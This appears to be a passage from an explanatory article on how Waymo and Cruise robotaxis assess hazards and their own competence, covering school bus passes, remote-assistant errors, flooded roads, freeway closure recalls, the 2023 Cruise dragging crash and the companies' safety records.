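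In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, the former federal adviser Missy Cummings calls for regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman wants proof that the taxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also bring down the mobile network, in which case the taxis could not reach even a large backup team.

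### A wrong answer about a school bus

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in Austin, Texas, in which an agent answered. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

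A Waymo taxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the taxi followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

The car's first response was right, and asking for help made the outcome worse. Waymo tells regulators and the public that its cars can reject bad advice. To do that well, a car has to weigh an answer against its own evidence:

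new odds = old odds × (chance of a wrong "No" / chance of a correct "No")

Suppose the car's estimate of the chance that the signals were active was 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the odds are 9 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.47, which leaves a 32% chance that the signals are active. Even with agents who are right 99% of the time, the chance is about 8%. Waiting for the bus to leave would probably take a minute or so, and a car that accounted for these risks would stay where it was. Nobody has published the Waymo's actual estimate. If it was 50%, a "No" from an agent who is right 95% of the time would reduce the chance to 5%.

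In Austin, the car may have relied too much on a remote agent, as the volunteers did on a robot's random reports. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether a slow connection or an agent without an American driving licence was to blame. Neither seems likely. The bus's signals were active throughout, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have changed what the agent saw, and the agent was in Michigan, while those with foreign licences work in the Philippines. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No".

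### Did the school-bus fix work?

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces cases of Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, and it then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it. Those cars moved out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

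In these cases the car selected the right fallback and then abandoned it. An old feature caused the error. It had worked acceptably until Waymo updated another part of the software, so a test of the feature before August would have been out of date by September.

Waymo installed a fix on all its cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions linked to the fault. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the company believes the update made its cars better than human drivers in this respect. Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, one just after a child had crossed in front of the car.

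More incidents followed the fix, including the January incident and another on 25 March (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The agency found that "a majority of incidents" happened after the date of the remedy (Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

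That finding shows that the fix did not end the problem, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the inquiry opened almost a year after the update. If the cars had illegally passed 20 buses in those two months and 30 in the next nine months of school, most of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. The January case also had another cause, an agent's wrong answer, which a change to the feature for priority vehicles can't correct.

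Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That period included the summer holiday, when few school buses run, and a car can break the law without getting a citation. A better measure is the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car passes illegally. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA requested the data needed to calculate this, including the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus. It also asked how Waymo assesses its cars' competence at obeying school bus signals, and what part remote assistance plays.

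Human drivers do badly on this measure too. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of school bus violations in Austin during the school year, the vast majority by people. But people also drive far more cars past those buses, so the totals can't show whether they are more or less careful than driverless taxis.

### Slowing down for floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) reports that on faster roads, the cars may slow but not stop when they detect such water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

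In this case the estimate was right, but slowing down was the wrong fallback. It is a good response to a large puddle, but it doesn't keep the car out of deep water. The recall report doesn't explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind.

Suppose a car loses control in half of its attempts to cross water that is too deep, and stopping in the lane leads to an equally serious crash once in 1,000 times. Stopping is then safer whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 1 in 500. If the car has already classed the water as potentially impassable, the chance is probably well above that.

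On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. In May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) described this as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development. Waymo also paused its service in Georgia and Texas that month because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

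### Closed freeway lanes

A car can't choose a fallback for a hazard it doesn't recognise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymos in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

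The company attributes the May events to some cars either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, the car may have recognised the zone and entered it anyway, which would be a failure of the fallback. One passenger told CBS News that his taxi sped up among the construction signs that month while police pursued it.

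Waymo stopped freeway driving again and updated its software in June. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also enabled remote agents to do more to help a car that had entered a zone. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to overtake highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police weave across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Hogan admits in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The software could have done the same without identifying the traffic break if it had treated police cars weaving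 with their lights on as a reason for caution.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo pointed out that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV saw a pattern that earlier corrections had not fixed (Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Five events in one day in Phoenix, seven in one day in May and three together in November support the DMV's view. The cars run the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too.

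The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two further recalls that the company filed on 19 November. One was for the closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

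That crash shows why a car also has to assess whether its information is still current. If an officer waves a car forward and then disappears behind a lorry, the signal may still apply, or the officer may now be signalling the car to stop. A human driver who remembers the officer will usually creep forward or wait. Software that uses only what its sensors currently detect may go back to following the ordinary rules of the junction, which the officer was there to override.

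### Operating limits in place of self-assessment

Waymo responded to both the flood and the freeway incidents by narrowing the conditions in which its cars may drive. Such a limit is an assessment that people make for the whole fleet before the trip. It works even if a car can't recognise the hazard, because the car never reaches it. The flood restrictions took effect within a day, while the software remedy took much longer.

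A limit on where driverless taxis can drive protects only against hazards the company knows about. Suppose a fleet meets 100 freeway closures a month and wrongly enters five of them. The company then gets a list of 80 planned closures and routes its cars around them. If the cars were equally bad at recognising every kind of closure, they would now enter only one of the remaining 20 each month. But if four of the five errors involved emergency closures, which are not on any list, the cars would still enter four, and avoiding 80 closures would have prevented only one error.

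Limits also reduce service, which gives a company a reason to keep them narrow. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., more than eight hours of each school day. Waymo refused. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (Wilkins, in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*).

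Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what rule a company should use to decide when to stand down after its cars repeatedly break traffic law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Either measure would have cost money, but stopping would also have removed a service that Waymo believes is safer than the human drivers who would replace it. If Waymo is right, a full stop for eight hours a day could have caused more injuries than it prevented. A smaller limit, such as keeping the cars off streets with bus stops during those hours, would have cost less and kept more of the service running.

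### Cruise's misjudged collision

An operating limit would have done little to prevent the crash that led to the end of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mainly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, in central San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then moved off with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent that reconstructs the event.

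| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the pedestrian in the next lane | Did not plan for a collision between the two |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane | Tracked her only intermittently |
| −0.25 | She was lying just ahead | Detected an obstacle and began to brake and steer |
| 0 | The front bumper hit her at 18.6 miles an hour | Recorded an impact on the side of the car |
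| 1.78 | The car stopped | Decided to pull over |
| 1.83 | The car moved off, dragging her | Looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane |
| 3.8 | She resisted the car's motion | Activated traction control |
| 5.8 | One rear wheel had turned differently from the others | Diagnosed a fault and ordered an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest about 6 metres farther on | |

Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable. To avoid it, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, at the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane. A human driver typically needs at least 1.1 seconds to react even to an expected hazard. But an attentive driver would have felt the collision and checked before driving on.

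The software detected a collision but misjudged where the impact had occurred. The pedestrian was lying so low that the car's laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but only to pull over out of the traffic after this kind of side impact. Exponent found that recognising her as a pedestrian would have made no difference, because the software responded in the same way to every object that was not a vehicle.

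A second mistake then kept the car from staying where it was. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software did not classify its position as a place to stop. If either the location of the impact or the map had been correct, the car would probably not have moved again.

The car finally stopped because a consistency check found that one wheel's rotation did not closely match that of the others. The software wrongly attributed the mismatch to a fault in the car, but stopping was the right response. A camera on the left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them.

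Pulling over after a collision usually protects the passengers and the traffic behind, and Waymo also designs its cars to pull over. The maneuver is safe only if the car has correctly identified what it hit and where that is now. The Cruise car paused for about a twentieth of a second before moving off, too briefly for a remote agent to check. In an ordinary collision, waiting for that check would have blocked a lane for a few minutes at most. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and told NHTSA that with its new software the car would have stayed still (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025)).

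A Waymo came closer to that response in January 2026, after it hit a child who had run out from behind a car near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the Waymo stopped in its lane almost at once, and a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed it to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

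The DMV suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after its crash, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the day after the crash. Staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event, but poor internet connections disrupted it in several meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead. Cruise has since closed down, so its remedy has no long-term service record.

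### The safety record and what critics want to know

Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. By November 2026, the company was reporting 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, according to Potter. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile has been falling (Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026)).

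This crash record is compatible with the failures in the recall reports because most of those failures hurt nobody. A car that passes a school bus or drives into a closed lane adds to the crash rate only if someone is in the way. The incidents still show situations in which the cars misjudge their own competence and could crash.

A software fault can also spread across a fleet, unlike one human driver's mistake. Waymo's August 2025 release put the same fault in handling school buses into thousands of cars within weeks. The company corrected that particular fault across the whole fleet in 12 days, faster than thousands of human drivers could be retrained.

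Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that regulators should ask whether the car and its remote assistant are safe together. Waymo's crash figures are partial evidence on that question, because they come from cars that had remote assistants, maps and operating limits to help them. For the same reason, they reveal little about how well the cars assess themselves without that help. The figures also come mostly from ordinary days, when an assistant was free to respond.

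Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help, and it treats the rate as a measure of how autonomous the cars are. Waymo objects that the raw number is not material, because the cars resolve most of their requests themselves, and adds that the rate per mile has fallen. The company has a point, since a car designed to be cautious may request help more often than one that takes more risks. But the rate is essential for planning, because a city that knew how many requests the cars send at a junction where the traffic lights are out could estimate how many agents the next power cut would require.

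The error rate of the agents' answers matters as much. Waymo logs and regularly audits every exchange between its agents and its cars. It could compare the answers with the cars' recordings to work out how often an agent is wrong about a school bus, and how often the car acts on the wrong answer.
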